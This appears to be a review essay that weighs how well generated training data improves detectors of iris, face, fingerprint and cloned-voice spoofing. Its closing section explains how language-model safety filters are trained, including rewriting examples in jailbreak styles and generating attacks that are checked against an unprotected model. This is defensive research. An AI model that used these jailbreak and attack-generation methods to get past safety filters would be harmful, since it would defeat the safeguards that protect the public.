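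Yadav and Ross built a generator that redraws a photograph of an eye as another class (bona fide, printed or with a cosmetic lens). An encoder turns the photograph into a set of numbers, and the generator draws the new picture from these numbers and the name of the target class. The discriminator tries to tell real pictures from generated ones and to name the class, so the generator is penalised if its "printed" eye does not look printed. As in a diffusion model, both real and generated pictures first receive varying amounts of noise, which makes training more stable. Another part of the loss penalises differences between the new picture and the original, so that the eye itself changes as little as possible.

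The originals came from CASIA-iris-fake, a collection of 7,780 real photographs. Since there are 7,780 generated pictures per class, the researchers probably translated each photograph into all three classes. They trained five detectors on one of two other collections, with and without the generated pictures. The mixing ratio was about 7 for the smaller collection, Berc-iris-fake, and 1.5 for LivDet-2017, which has 15,700 training pictures. They always tested a detector on a collection it had not been trained on. The table shows the true detection rate at a 1% false detection rate, first without and then with generated pictures.

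| Detector | Trained on LivDet-2017, tested on Berc | Trained on LivDet-2017, tested on LivDet-2020 | Trained on Berc, tested on LivDet-2017 | Trained on Berc, tested on LivDet-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 92.12 / 94.51% | 70.63 / 73.08% | 38.04 / 43.76% | 27.40 / 14.99% |
| AlexNet | 93.77 / 97.99% | 48.96 / 54.60% | 24.07 / 28.99% | 17.86 / 18.91% |
| ResNet-101 | 99.08 / 99.27% | 75.73 / 83.20% | 44.60 / 51.85% | 34.26 / 42.07% |
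| MobileNet-v2 | 97.44 / 98.90% | 76.51 / 79.39% | 55.70 / 57.11% | 20.79 / 24.75% |
| D-NetPAD | 93.41 / 98.72% | 70.15 / 70.88% | 51.33 / 54.36% | 21.03 / 52.99% |

According to the paper's tables, D-NetPAD improved from 93.41% to 98.72% on Berc-iris-fake and by only 0.73 points on LivDet-2020. The abstract highlights the larger gain but wrongly attributes it to LivDet-2020. The Berc-iris-fake test set has 546 attacks, so that gain amounts to 29 more attack pictures caught.

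The detection rate rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons, with a median change of 3.5 points. This is decent evidence that the generated pictures helped, though the 20 results are not independent because they come from only ten pairs of trained detectors.

The size of the gain is much less certain. In the last column, the same real and generated pictures raised D-NetPAD's detection rate by 32 points and lowered VGG-19's by 12. Part of the reason is the strict threshold. LivDet-2020 has 5,330 bona fide test pictures, so at a false detection rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the 53 that the detector scores as most likely to be attacks. If a few dozen bona fide pictures get very high scores, the threshold has to rise above most of them, and the detector then misses many attacks. This seems to have happened to VGG-19. At a rate of 2%, the generated pictures raised its detection rate from 38.72%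 to 43.67%.

D-NetPAD's large gain also appears at the 2% and 5% thresholds, so the choice of threshold does not explain it. It could still be partly luck, because Yadav and Ross report no repeated training runs, and training the same network from a different random start can give quite different results. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular detector will gain the average amount. At the 1% threshold, VGG-19 caught more than one attack in four when trained on real pictures alone, but only about one in seven when generated pictures were added.

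A larger real training set helped far more than the generated pictures did. On LivDet-2020, the five detectors trained on Berc alone caught 24% of attacks on average, and adding 23,340 generated pictures raised this to 31%. The detectors trained on LivDet-2017's real pictures alone caught 68%. That collection is also more varied, so its size does not explain the whole difference.

The experiment also didn't test adding the generator's source photographs directly to the training data, a comparison that Geng and colleagues made for photographs of aircraft. The generated eyes carry information from the CASIA photographs, including real prints and lenses, and the detectors without generated data were not trained on those photographs. The comparison would have shown whether the generator contributed anything beyond them. The paper is also unclear about the generator's training data, naming LivDet-2017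 in one passage and CASIA in another. If it was LivDet-2017, the detectors trained on Berc and tested on LivDet-2017 benefited indirectly from the same collection as their test images.

### Irises without real people

Some developers want to leave real people out of the training set, mainly for privacy. Mitcheff, Tinsley and Czajka (2024), in *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, tried this for detecting patterned contact lenses. They trained one GAN on 161,549 photographs of irises without such lenses and another on 21,253 photographs of irises with lenses from seven makers. Since a GAN can reproduce an eye from its training set, they used commercial iris recognition software to compare 10,000 generated irises without lenses to the real ones. After they removed those that matched a real eye or that the software could not process, 4,167 were left.

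They trained three kinds of detector on these and on 4,167 generated irises with lenses, then trained the same detectors on equal numbers of real pictures. They tested the detectors on real irises from five outside collections and averaged each result over five training runs. The detectors trained on real pictures reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for those trained on generated ones.

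This gap is large in practice. At the threshold where the detectors miss 10% of the lenses, those trained on real pictures raised false alarms on about 8.5% of bona fide eyes, and those trained on generated pictures did so on 22% to 27%. Mitcheff and colleagues suspect that the generated irises vary too little in brightness and sharpness.

The cameras may have added to the problem. The pictures without contact lenses all came from one camera model, and most or all of the pictures with them came from two others. A generator would probably imitate the differences between cameras, so a detector could partly learn to recognise the camera. However, the real images used for comparison seem to come from similar sources, so this may have affected training on both real and generated data.

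### Blended passport photos

Generated faces have worked better for detecting morphs, which are blends of two people's faces. If a passport office accepts a morph, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. In *Privacy-friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors*, Damer, Fontanillo López and colleagues (2022) used a GAN to make 500,000 faces and kept the 100,000 that an automatic check rated best for face recognition. They used half of these as the bona fide class.

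To make morphs from the other half, software located points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and joined them into triangles. It then moved the triangles of two faces towards common positions and averaged their colours. After the team removed blends with visible faults, the collection, called SMDD, had 30,000 morphs and 50,000 bona fide faces. Only half of each is meant for training.

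In this design, unlike in many generated training sets, a detector can't use the generator's traces to tell bona fide faces from morphs, because both come from the same GAN. Although the faces are generated, the traces of morphing are genuine, because a fraudster could use the same software.

Damer and colleagues trained three detectors on SMDD and on four small real collections. The table shows equal error rates on morphs of people from a London portrait collection that none of the detectors had been trained on. Each range covers the three detectors, and the last column uses the best real training set for each detector.

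| Morphing tool used in the test | Trained on SMDD | Trained on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, the tool behind SMDD | 2.4–5.4% | 6.9–14.0% |
| FaceMorpher | 2.2–3.9% | 6.3–10.9% |
| WebMorph | 9.9–16.7% | 20.6–30.9% |
| StyleGAN2, a GAN | 9.0–16.6% | 13.4–19.6% |

Training on SMDD gave the lowest error in every case. The result for StyleGAN2 is the most surprising, because SMDD's faces come from a version of the same GAN and half of them are labelled bona fide, which could have taught the detectors to accept GAN morphs. This may have done some harm, but the detectors trained on real faces had higher error.

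The comparison mostly reflects the size of the training sets, since the real ones had between 181 and 500 morphs each. SMDD's advantage is also less consistent at strict thresholds. When the detectors could miss only 1% of the OpenCV morphs, two of the three did better after training on one of the real collections. One of these two wrongly rejected 26% of bona fide portraits after training on SMDD and 17% after training on real faces, a difference of 19 of the 204 bona fide portraits in the test.

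*SYN-MAD 2022* (Huber, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up competition in which entrants had to train on generated faces. Twelve teams took part, and seven entries were valid. For the test, the organisers blended the faces of 500 pairs of similar-looking people, using three landmark tools and two GAN methods (*Greedy-DiM*, 2024). Similar pairs make stronger attacks because the blend resembles both people. But the faces came from the same London collection of 102 people in neutral light, so the competition tested stronger morphs but not new cameras.

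SynthASpoof applies a similar idea to presentation attacks. Its bona fide class consists of generated faces, and its attacks are photographs of those faces printed or displayed on screens. According to Mitcheff and colleagues, detectors trained on this collection gave promising results on real faces, including in a 2023 competition. Someone still has to make the physical attacks, but they show no real person's face. A possible weakness is that only the attacks passed through a camera, so a detector could learn to treat ordinary camera noise as a sign of an attack, even though images of genuine faces at a border gate contain it too.

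### Fake fingerprints

*SpoofGAN* (Grosz and Jain, 2022) generates fingerprints in three steps. A GAN first draws a black-and-white pattern of ridges. Software then rotates, shifts and stretches it, as happens when someone presses a finger on a reader more than once. Finally, another network adds the greyscale texture of live skin or of a fake made from a material such as gelatine or silicone. Each material has its own texture network, and for some materials the researchers had only about 50 real pictures.

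They trained a detector on different combinations of real and generated prints and tested it on three real collections. The detection rates below are for a false detection rate of 0.2%.

| Training data | LivDet 2015 | LivDet 2013 | Government test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated live and fake prints | 36.53% | 42.30% | 56.08% |
| The same, plus real live prints | 80.11% | 73.00% | 86.86% |
| Real live and fake prints | 99.52% | 84.40% | 100% |
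| All of these | 100% | 98.60% | 100% |

Detectors trained only on generated data did badly, but using real live prints made up much of the shortfall. One likely reason is that generated live prints differ slightly from real ones, which matters a great deal when the detector may wrongly flag only one genuine finger in 500. With many real live prints but only generated fakes, a developer's detector would still miss between 13% and 27% of attacks, so the generated fakes did not replace real ones.

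In their abstract, Grosz and Jain report a dramatic improvement on all three collections, but on two of them almost no improvement was possible. On LivDet 2015, the detector trained on real prints missed only seven of 1,448 fakes. The gain on LivDet 2013 is substantial, but the generator had learned from 3,366 real fakes in a government collection, several times as many as LivDet 2013 has for training. Grosz and Jain did not test adding those real fakes directly to the detector's training data, so here too the gain may come from the additional real data used to train the generator.

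In their most practical result, one of the detector's two networks did about as well on LivDet 2015 with a quarter of the real training data plus generated prints as with all the real data alone. So a team that already has a good generator could avoid much of the work of making fakes for a new detector, at least for materials the generator was trained on.

### Simulated prints and screens

Developers can also take a genuine picture and add only the marks of an attack. For faces, *Improving Face Anti-Spoofing by 3D Virtual Synthesis* (2019) simulated printed photographs that an attacker bends and rotates in front of the camera. *Deep Frequent Spatial Temporal Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) instead copied marks such as moiré and colour distortion from real attacks. These marks show up in particular parts of an image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much fine and coarse pattern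 the image contains. The researchers replaced those parts of a live face's spectrum with the same parts from a real attack. They needed to print only about a hundred faces, and could then transfer the marks to videos of thousands of people.

According to the survey of the field in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), more recent work adds blur and moiré in similar ways or uses a diffusion model to turn a real face into a fake one. For identity cards, Das and colleagues describe the method in which the generator keeps producing new distortions while the detector trains. These methods have a sound basis because the picture under the marks is real, so only the marks can be wrong. For the same reason, a detector trained this way learns about the printers and screens that the simulation covers, and possibly little else.

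SMDD allows a rough estimate of how much worse a detector performs when its training set has no print effects. Its morphs are purely digital, and Damer and colleagues tested the detectors on one set of morphs both as digital files and after printing and scanning. The equal error rates were 15% to 19% on the digital files and 19% to 24% on the printed and scanned versions, a rise of three to four points for each detector. Training on real printed and scanned pictures instead lowered the error rate for two of the detectors and raised it for the third, but the real training set had only 181 morphs.

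### Detectors trained only on real faces

Another approach is to train the detector only on genuine faces, which is appealing because nobody can list all future attacks. Some of these one-class methods still use a crude kind of generated data. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of genuine faces, draw random points from it and treat these points as fakes.

Jiang and colleagues use CLIP, which can classify a picture by finding the closest of several text prompts. They keep CLIP fixed and train the prompts, which are sets of numbers rather than ordinary phrases. One prompt stands for real faces and twelve for unknown attacks. Training brings the first close to pictures of real faces and pushes the others away from them. Two more terms in the loss keep the attack prompts different from one another and, on average, close to 21 descriptions of fake faces that the researchers compiled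 from ChatGPT's answers.

They trained on the real faces in one collection and tested on another with 14 kinds of attack. The error in the table averages the share of attacks missed and the share of real faces wrongly flagged, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Attacks in training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AD | random points near real faces | 51.17% |
| OC-CNN | none | 48.37% |
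| CoOp, prompts for CLIP | real attacks of other kinds | 30.01% |
| OC-SCMNet | artificial maps of spoofing signs | 26.23% |
| Jiang and colleagues, prompts for CLIP | none | 18.89% |

Random points near the real faces were useless as stand-ins for attacks in a new collection. The best method used no attack pictures, but it relied on outside knowledge from CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures on the web, and from ChatGPT, which supplied descriptions of typical fakes. As with a pretrained image generator, much of the benefit probably comes from the data used to train the model.

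It also beat CoOp, an earlier way of training prompts for CLIP, even though CoOp's training data included real attacks. CoOp used a single prompt for all fakes, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this prompt overfitted the training attacks, so the result does not show that training on attack examples is harmful.

The error averaged 18.89% but varied widely between attacks. It was 1.53% for mannequins and 2.35% for make-up that imitates another person, but 38.14% for make-up that hides the wearer's identity and 40.51% for novelty glasses. Someone wearing heavy make-up or odd glasses still has a real face, so a detector trained only on real faces has little basis for rejecting it. To catch attacks like these, a developer probably needs to train the detector on examples of them, whether real or generated. The researchers did not compare their method with training on generated attacks, so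 it is unclear which would work better on the other kinds of attack.

### New attacks and new cameras

Most of the gains from generated data come from tests with familiar kinds of attack. Grosz and Jain leave new fingerprint materials to future work. Yadav and Ross tried an unseen attack in an experiment mainly about retraining the generator on its own output. When they left pictures of cosmetic lenses out of training, D-NetPAD's detection rate fell from 98.73% to 85.10%. They say this was on LivDet-2020, but their table gives 70.88% for that dataset, and the 98.73% fits their result on Berc-iris-fake. They also don't report results for a detector trained without lenses on real pictures alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 85.10% is due to generated data.

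The detectors trained on SMDD, whose morphs all come from one tool, did well on morphs from a similar tool, FaceMorpher, but their equal error rates were about three to eight times as high on morphs from WebMorph. On morphs from an older GAN, with faces only 64 pixels wide, their equal error rate was 43% to 44%, close to guessing. Damer and colleagues consider these GAN morphs a minor threat because they look unrealistic and rarely fool face recognition. Still, one of the detectors had an error of only 0.4% on them after training on the same kind of morph, so the images contained signs of morphing that training on SMDD had not taught the detectors to use.

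A change in the source photographs can matter as much as a change in the attack. Three of the test sets contain morphs made with OpenCV, the tool also used to make SMDD. The detectors' equal error rates were 2% to 5% on the London portraits, 15% to 19% on high-resolution web photographs and 27% to 30% on the 64-pixel faces. The sets differ in other ways, such as the tool's settings, but none contains a new kind of attack. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect without generated data. On the collection with 14 kinds of attack, their error was 12.13% when the real training faces came from that collection and 18.89% when they came from another. In the opposite direction, the error rose from 4.16% to 15.18%.

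Yadav and Ross's generated irises helped detection on new collections, which generally involve different cameras and people, but the improvement was small compared with the drop in detection from changing collections. D-NetPAD, trained on LivDet-2017 and generated pictures, caught 98.72% of the attacks in one new collection and 70.88% in the other.

Detectors trained on real attacks have the same difficulty. Manasa and colleagues took five published detectors and, without retraining them, tested them on their nylon masks. When people wore the masks over their faces, the equal error rate ranged from 1.95% for the best detector to 17.41% for the worst. Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, trained on different combinations of public collections. For the worst detector, the standard deviation across these versions was 20.8 points, larger than the average.

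## Does generated speech help to catch cloned voices?

Developers train nearly all detectors of cloned voices on generated speech, because it provides actual examples of the attack rather than substitutes for them. They have to decide which synthesisers to include, how many recordings to take from each, and whether imitations that are easier to make can replace some of those recordings.

### How a voice detector learns

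Most current detectors combine a pretrained speech model with a small classifier. The speech model turns a recording into a sequence of numerical features, and the classifier turns these features into a score. The speech model first learns from thousands of hours of ordinary recordings without labels, for instance by predicting hidden pieces of the audio. Developers then usually train both parts on labelled bona fide and fake speech. A common combination is the speech model XLS-R, which has about 300 million parameters, and the classifier AASIST.

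Much of the training data comes from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015 with 16 hours of training speech and five generation methods. The 2019 edition has 2,580 real and 22,800 fake training recordings from 20 speakers. ASVspoof 5, from 2024, has about 182,000 recordings and eight generation methods. Other collections, such as SpoofCeleb with 2.5 million recordings, are much larger.

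### More recordings or more synthesisers?

*Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (Yi, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger training sets make better detectors. They trained the same XLS-R and AASIST detector on random samples of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of two datasets, ASVspoof 5 and the Chinese and English Speechfake-BD. Every sample kept all the generation methods, so only the number of recordings changed.

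On Speechfake-BD's own test set, training on half the data worked as well as training on all of it. On other datasets, the detector mostly did best with 20% of Speechfake-BD, or about 141,000 recordings, and got worse with more. For ASVspoof 5, the best share was 10% or 20%. Yi and colleagues suggest that the detector overfits to the generation methods in the training set. They report no repeated runs, so the exact best share is uncertain.

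In a second experiment, they took 1,000 fake recordings for each generation method in four datasets and added 10,000 real recordings. They compared this composite set with the four full datasets. The table shows equal error rates on three outside collections: In-the-Wild (internet clips of celebrities and politicians), VoiceWukong, and FSW (recordings from social media).

| Training set | Hours | Generation methods | In-the-Wild | VoiceWukong | FSW | Average |
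|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 94 | 53 | 2.06% | 19.46% | 17.58% | 13.03% |
| Speechfake-BD | 859 | 30 | 2.63% | 26.28% | 23.64% | 17.52% |
| SpoofCeleb | 1,982 | 10 | 3.57% | 23.58% | 31.85% | 19.67% |
| CD-ADD | 278 | 5 | 9.83% | 25.20% | 29.91% | 21.65% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 604 | 8 | 17.20% | 32.52% | 34.05% | 27.92% |

The smallest set gave the lowest error on all three collections, so the number of hours matters less than what is in them. It is less clear that the number of generation methods made the difference, because ASVspoof 5 has more methods and more hours than CD-ADD but gave higher error on all three collections. The composite set also mixes fakes from four datasets, with different speakers and recording conditions, and has a larger share of bona fide speech than three of the other four sets. The count of 53 methods includes some that appear in more than one dataset.

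The comparison with Speechfake-BD is the cleanest, because all the bona fide speech in the composite set comes from that dataset. But Yi and colleagues trained on the whole of Speechfake-BD, although their first experiment had shown that training on a fifth of it usually works better on outside data. A sample of that size would have made a fairer comparison and would probably have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one kind of detector.

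Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, studied variety in sources and in generators separately. They first varied the number of sources (the collections of real speech from which the fakes were derived) while using the same four generators. In other experiments, they varied the number of generators while keeping the number of sources at two. They ran every setting three times with different random combinations and tested on ten outside datasets.

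Variety mattered more than the amount of data, for both sources and generators. Using an eighth of the data from each of eight sources consistently worked better than using all the data from one source, although the total was the same. With 16 generators, 2,500 recordings from each were enough for the best overall result. More sources lowered the equal error rate, while more generators mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold and had a less consistent effect on the equal error rate. Since Yi and colleagues measured only the equal error rate, some of the gain they attribute to generation methods may come from mixing sources.

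Huang, Mao and Qian then pooled twelve existing datasets, about 6,400 hours of recordings, which gave an average equal error rate of 3.29%. Limiting each combination of source and generator to 500 recordings left about 200 hours but lowered the error to 2.77%. Keeping all the recordings but drawing less often from the largest groups gave the lowest error, 2.34%. As with generated images, how often the examples were sampled mattered more than how many there were, so developers can keep surplus recordings if they sample the largest groups less often.

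*Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt to improve detection through scale, a family of detectors called AntiDeepfake trained on 74,000 hours of speech, about 56,000 of them bona fide. The largest model, with 2.2 billion parameters, had an equal error rate of 1.23% on In-the-Wild, compared with 2.06% for Yi and colleagues' 94-hour composite set. Much of that lead seems to come from the size of the model. An AntiDeepfake detector with 317 million parameters, close to the size of Yi and colleagues' detector, scored 2.90%, or 2.00% when trained without artificial distortions, so the much smaller training set did about as well on this one test.

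AntiDeepfake is also a poor example of scale without variety, because its training data come from 29 sources and cover more than 100 languages. However, over 50,000 of the hours are bona fide speech from a single collection. Huang, Mao and Qian compared it with their own detector, trained on 12,000 hours selected and weighted for variety. Their detector, with about 300 million parameters, had an average error rate of 2.14% on eight outside test sets, against 3.94% for the largest AntiDeepfake model. They had also added speech from recent synthesisers, which may explain part of the difference.

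### Cheap attacks from a vocoder

Generating speech with many different synthesisers takes a lot of work if a developer has to set up each one. More than ten organisations worked for over six months on the ASVspoof 2019 database, according to *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2022). Wang and Yamagishi instead used only the vocoder, the last component of most synthesisers, which turns a spectrogram (a chart of the strength of each frequency over time) into sound. They computed spectrograms from real recordings and used vocoders to turn them back into audio. The copies keep the words and voice of the originals but also contain traces of the vocoder, and making them requires no transcript.

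Earlier researchers had done this with older, simpler vocoders. Wang and Yamagishi used four neural vocoders to make 10,320 fakes from the 2,580 bona fide training recordings of ASVspoof 2019. The table compares the equal error rates of detectors trained on either these fakes or the original ASVspoof ones.

| Test set | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 fakes | Trained on vocoded copies |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 | 7.53% | 24.39% |
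| ASVspoof 2021, hidden part without silences | 28.80% | 21.43% |
| In-the-Wild | 26.65% | 19.45% |

The ASVspoof fakes worked far better only on the ordinary ASVspoof test, probably because the detector had learned to use the length of silences, a quirk of these datasets. Vocoded copies have the same timing as their originals, so a detector can't learn this shortcut from them. The best training method put each original and its copies in the same batch, and added random distortions and an extra loss term to separate the two classes. It lowered the error on In-the-Wild to 7.55%.

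The way the copies are made affects the error. On In-the-Wild, it was 36.46% with vocoders that had not been adapted to the ASVspoof recordings, and 41.06% with another set that worked at a higher sampling rate. The higher rate meant that the audio had to be converted twice, which may leave artifacts that real attacks lack.

Wang and Yamagishi (2023) followed up with *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, for which they made more than 9,000 hours of copies. Further pretraining the speech model on these, without labels, lowered the equal error rate over all test sets from 11.13% to 10.54%. Giving the classifier the difference between the features of the old and new speech models lowered it to 9.07%. The large collection was less useful as labelled training data. When it replaced a ten-hour set of copies, the error rate of a detector that combined both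 speech models in one rose from 9.98% to 12.26%, while that of a plain detector barely changed.

Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, found a larger benefit at Microsoft. They added about 214,000 fakes made with vocoders and similar components to a mixture of public and new datasets. At a false detection rate of 1%, the share of attacks missed on In-the-Wild fell from 28.0% to 3.3%. On ASVspoof 5, the share missed rose slightly, from 46.7% to 48.4%, even though the equal error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.5%. They also added about 264,000 bona fide recordings, so the fakes may not explain all of the improvement.

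For telephone fraud, Delgado and colleagues found it more useful to send cloned voices through real phone calls, either directly or from a loudspeaker. A cloned voice on the telephone has passed through a microphone, a network or both, so a clean file from the synthesiser lacks some features of the attack. Adding these phone calls to the training data reduced the share of missed attacks on ASVspoof 5 to 28.4%. The team also recorded 80 people acting out genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank. With all the training data, the detector they considered best caught 88.2% of the cloned voices fed directly into these calls and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, again at a false detection rate of 1%.

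It is unclear whether vocoded copies could replace full synthesisers altogether. Ge and colleagues raise the possibility because an earlier detector based on such copies did slightly better than an AntiDeepfake model of similar size after both were trained further on recent fakes. But the two detectors also differed in other ways, so the copies may not explain the result.

### Is re-encoded speech genuine or fake?

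A neural audio codec compresses speech into a short sequence of codes, called tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Engineers developed codecs to save storage and bandwidth, but many new voice cloners also use them. A language model predicts the tokens for a sentence in the victim's voice, and the codec's decoder turns them into audio. Real speech that has passed through the codec can therefore carry the same trace of the decoder as a cloned voice, and researchers disagree about how to label it.

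Some researchers label re-encoded speech as fake. *CodecFake* (2024) used only re-encoded speech for its fake class, because the decoder is the only component shared by codec-based cloners of different designs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 31 codec models in *CodecFake+*. They use the re-encoded recordings as a proxy for cloned speech because most codec-based cloners are not publicly available. Xie and colleagues also labelled re-encoded speech as fake in a separate dataset, also named Codecfake.

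Subramani, Ali and Malik (2026), in *LJ-SPOOF*, reject the labelling used by Chen and by Xie. They argue that a detector should look for manipulated content, emotion or voice, and that re-encoding changes none of these. They therefore label re-encoded and vocoded real speech as bona fide in their dataset of one speaker and 30 families of synthesisers, and label speech processed in these ways as fake only if it was already synthetic. Their principle would also rule out Wang and Yamagishi's vocoded copies as attack examples. They report no detection experiments to support their argument.

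Both sides have a point, because re-encoded speech can stand in for cloned voices but is also compressed genuine speech. Chen and colleagues' results show that training on it can help to detect cloned voices. A detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 18.9% on voices from 17 codec-based cloners. Training on ASVspoof 5 plus re-encoded speech from three selected codec models gave 8.40%, although pooling all 31 models gave 50%, no better than guessing. The 8.40% is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the three models for their results on the same test voices. All the genuine speech in the test was also unprocessed, so the test did not measure false alarms on compressed genuine speech.

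Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, compared the two labels directly. Their training set already contained voices from four recent cloners. During training, they replaced each bona fide recording half the time with a re-encoded version, which they labelled either bona fide or fake. The table gives equal error rates for an XLS-R and AASIST detector, calculated from their reported changes. In each cell, the first figure is for unprocessed bona fide test speech and the second is for re-encoded bona fide test speech.

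| Codec used in training | Re-encoded speech labelled bona fide | Re-encoded speech labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.7 / 22.1% | 10.7 / 22.1% |
| EnCodec | 11.0 / 15.0% | 12.4 / 27.4% |
| Mimi | 8.7 / 11.3% | 11.5 / 27.0% |
| DAC | 7.9 / 13.4% | 16.0 / 30.6% |
| XCodec2 | 12.7 / 21.7% | 11.3 / 21.3% |

For the first three codecs, the bona fide label worked much better when the test contained compressed genuine speech. The fake label raised the error even on unprocessed speech, where it should have been most useful. One likely reason these results differ from Chen and colleagues' is that this detector already had real examples of codec-based cloning in its training data, so it gained little from substitutes.

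Labelling a codec's output bona fide can also make cloned voices harder to detect. The codec Mimi is designed mainly for speech synthesis, and a voice cloner called CSM uses its decoder. When Xiao and colleagues labelled Mimi's output bona fide, the error on CSM's voices rose from 7.5% to 14.3% for one detector and from 4.3% to 16.3% for another. They conclude that the right label depends on what the codec is for. A bank whose customers call through an app with a neural codec, for instance, can hardly label that codec's output fake.

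*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) tested how existing detectors handle compression by passing both real and fake recordings through seven neural codecs. On one dataset, the equal error rate of the largest AntiDeepfake model rose from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%. Ge and colleagues, who trained that model, had stated that codec speech should not count as deepfake speech, but they trained the model to detect it along with other artefacts, so its score measures processing as much as fakery. Training the model to detect codec speech is not the only cause of the errors, since the equal error rate of a detector trained without re-encoded speech also rose, from 10.16% to 38.57%, on the same dataset.

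Abdullah and colleagues address this by re-encoding both real and fake speech without changing the labels, and by adding a loss that keeps a recording's features similar before and after compression. Their method gave an average equal error rate of 12.77% on compressed speech, compared with 28.67% for the existing detectors. They trained and tested on the same seven codecs, so the error rate may be higher on codecs the detector was not trained on. The average can also hide differences between real and fake speech. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that codecs affect the two very unequally, and that the pattern differs between codecs.

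### Old detectors and new voices

Detectors quickly become outdated. *Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?* (Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues, 2025) tested RawNet2, a detector without a pretrained speech model, trained on ASVspoof 2019. Its equal error rate was 4.60% on the 2019 test set, 14.73% on the 2021 set and 40.67% on the 2024 set. On emotional and neutral speech from three newer synthesisers, it was 42% to 43%. Emotion explains little of this, because the error on neutral speech alone was 38% to 42%.

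*The Generalization Gap* (García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues, 2026) reports that four small detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 all fell close to chance on modern voices. Some seemed more accurate than others only because they labelled most speech as fake. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a commercial detector, reports that nine of eleven downloadable detectors were right on only 48% to 63% of clips in a recent benchmark. The company has an interest in that result, but the result agrees with the academic ones.

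Large pretrained models slow the decline but don't stop it. AntiDeepfake's best equal error rate was 25.78% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024. Huang, Mao and Qian also tested AntiDeepfake's largest model on nine commercial synthesisers. The model caught over 99% of the fakes from Google and OpenAI but only 39.88% of those from Qwen3, while their own best detector caught 87.32% of the Qwen3 fakes. The test included no real speech, so part of the difference could come from their detector labelling more speech of any kind as fake.

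Training on newer examples helps considerably. Further training on Deepfake-Eval-2024's training data lowered the error of AntiDeepfake's best model on the test data to 8.29%, using clips of up to 50 seconds. After this further training, the earlier 74,000 hours of training data made little difference to the largest model, whose error on four-second clips was 12.14% with them and 12.88% without.

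Training a detector on fakes from one new synthesiser can help it catch fakes from another. Mahapatra and colleagues trained RawNet2 further on 4,800 fakes from CosyVoice and 4,800 real recordings, and its error on voices from StyleTTS2 fell from about 43% to 9.65%. The training and test sets used the same collection of real speech, which probably made the task easier.

The training set needs the old voices as well as the new ones. When trained on ASVspoof 5, Xiao and colleagues' two detectors had equal error rates of 8% to 9% on that dataset and 31% to 33% on the newer codec-based voices. When trained only on the newer voices, they had rates of 10% to 11% on those voices but 52% and 68% on ASVspoof 5, which is worse than guessing.

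## Can a safety filter for a language model be trained mostly on generated text?

Real examples of dangerous requests to a chatbot are harder to obtain than real cloned-voice attacks, which a developer can produce by running a synthesiser. Very few people ask for help with a chemical weapon, and those who do have reason to disguise it. Their conversations are private, and a company needs the filter before it releases a new model, when nobody has attacked that model yet. A collection of correct answers to dangerous questions would also be a hazard in itself.

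Once someone has described the danger, a language model can write labelled requests and answers in any quantity, but the generated text can still be hazardous. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for chatbots and AI agents, used an uncensored model to write many of its examples and warns that the resulting data need careful handling.

Most developers mix generated text with collected examples. *BARRED* (2026) describes a way to train a filter from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. According to the paper, generated text used alone may lack variety, and it may not be faithful to the policy, which produces wrong labels. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a paper from Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) treat the label on every generated example as weak and consider cleaning essential.

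### From written rules to training examples

The best-documented filters of this kind are the Constitutional Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues developed at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to block and which to allow. Anthropic's announcement of the method gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

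For the filter against chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering restricted chemicals. The permitted list is much longer and includes harmless chemistry, such as common medicines and school experiments, and everyday topics unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as forging an identity card, because this filter is meant to stop only one kind of harm.

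A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes queries for all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals, which could otherwise end up in the training set labelled as harmful answers.

The next step, augmentation, produces more versions of each example. Software translates it, paraphrases it, changes the instructions that precede the conversation, or rewrites it in the style of a known jailbreak, sometimes combining several of these. The label stays the same, so the filter learns to recognize a forbidden request even when it is in another language or reworded as a jailbreak. This step is mainly meant to reduce missed attacks.

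The team also trained the prototype on new attacks generated by a language model and found that these improved it. They left the generated attacks out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. They advise other developers to check that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

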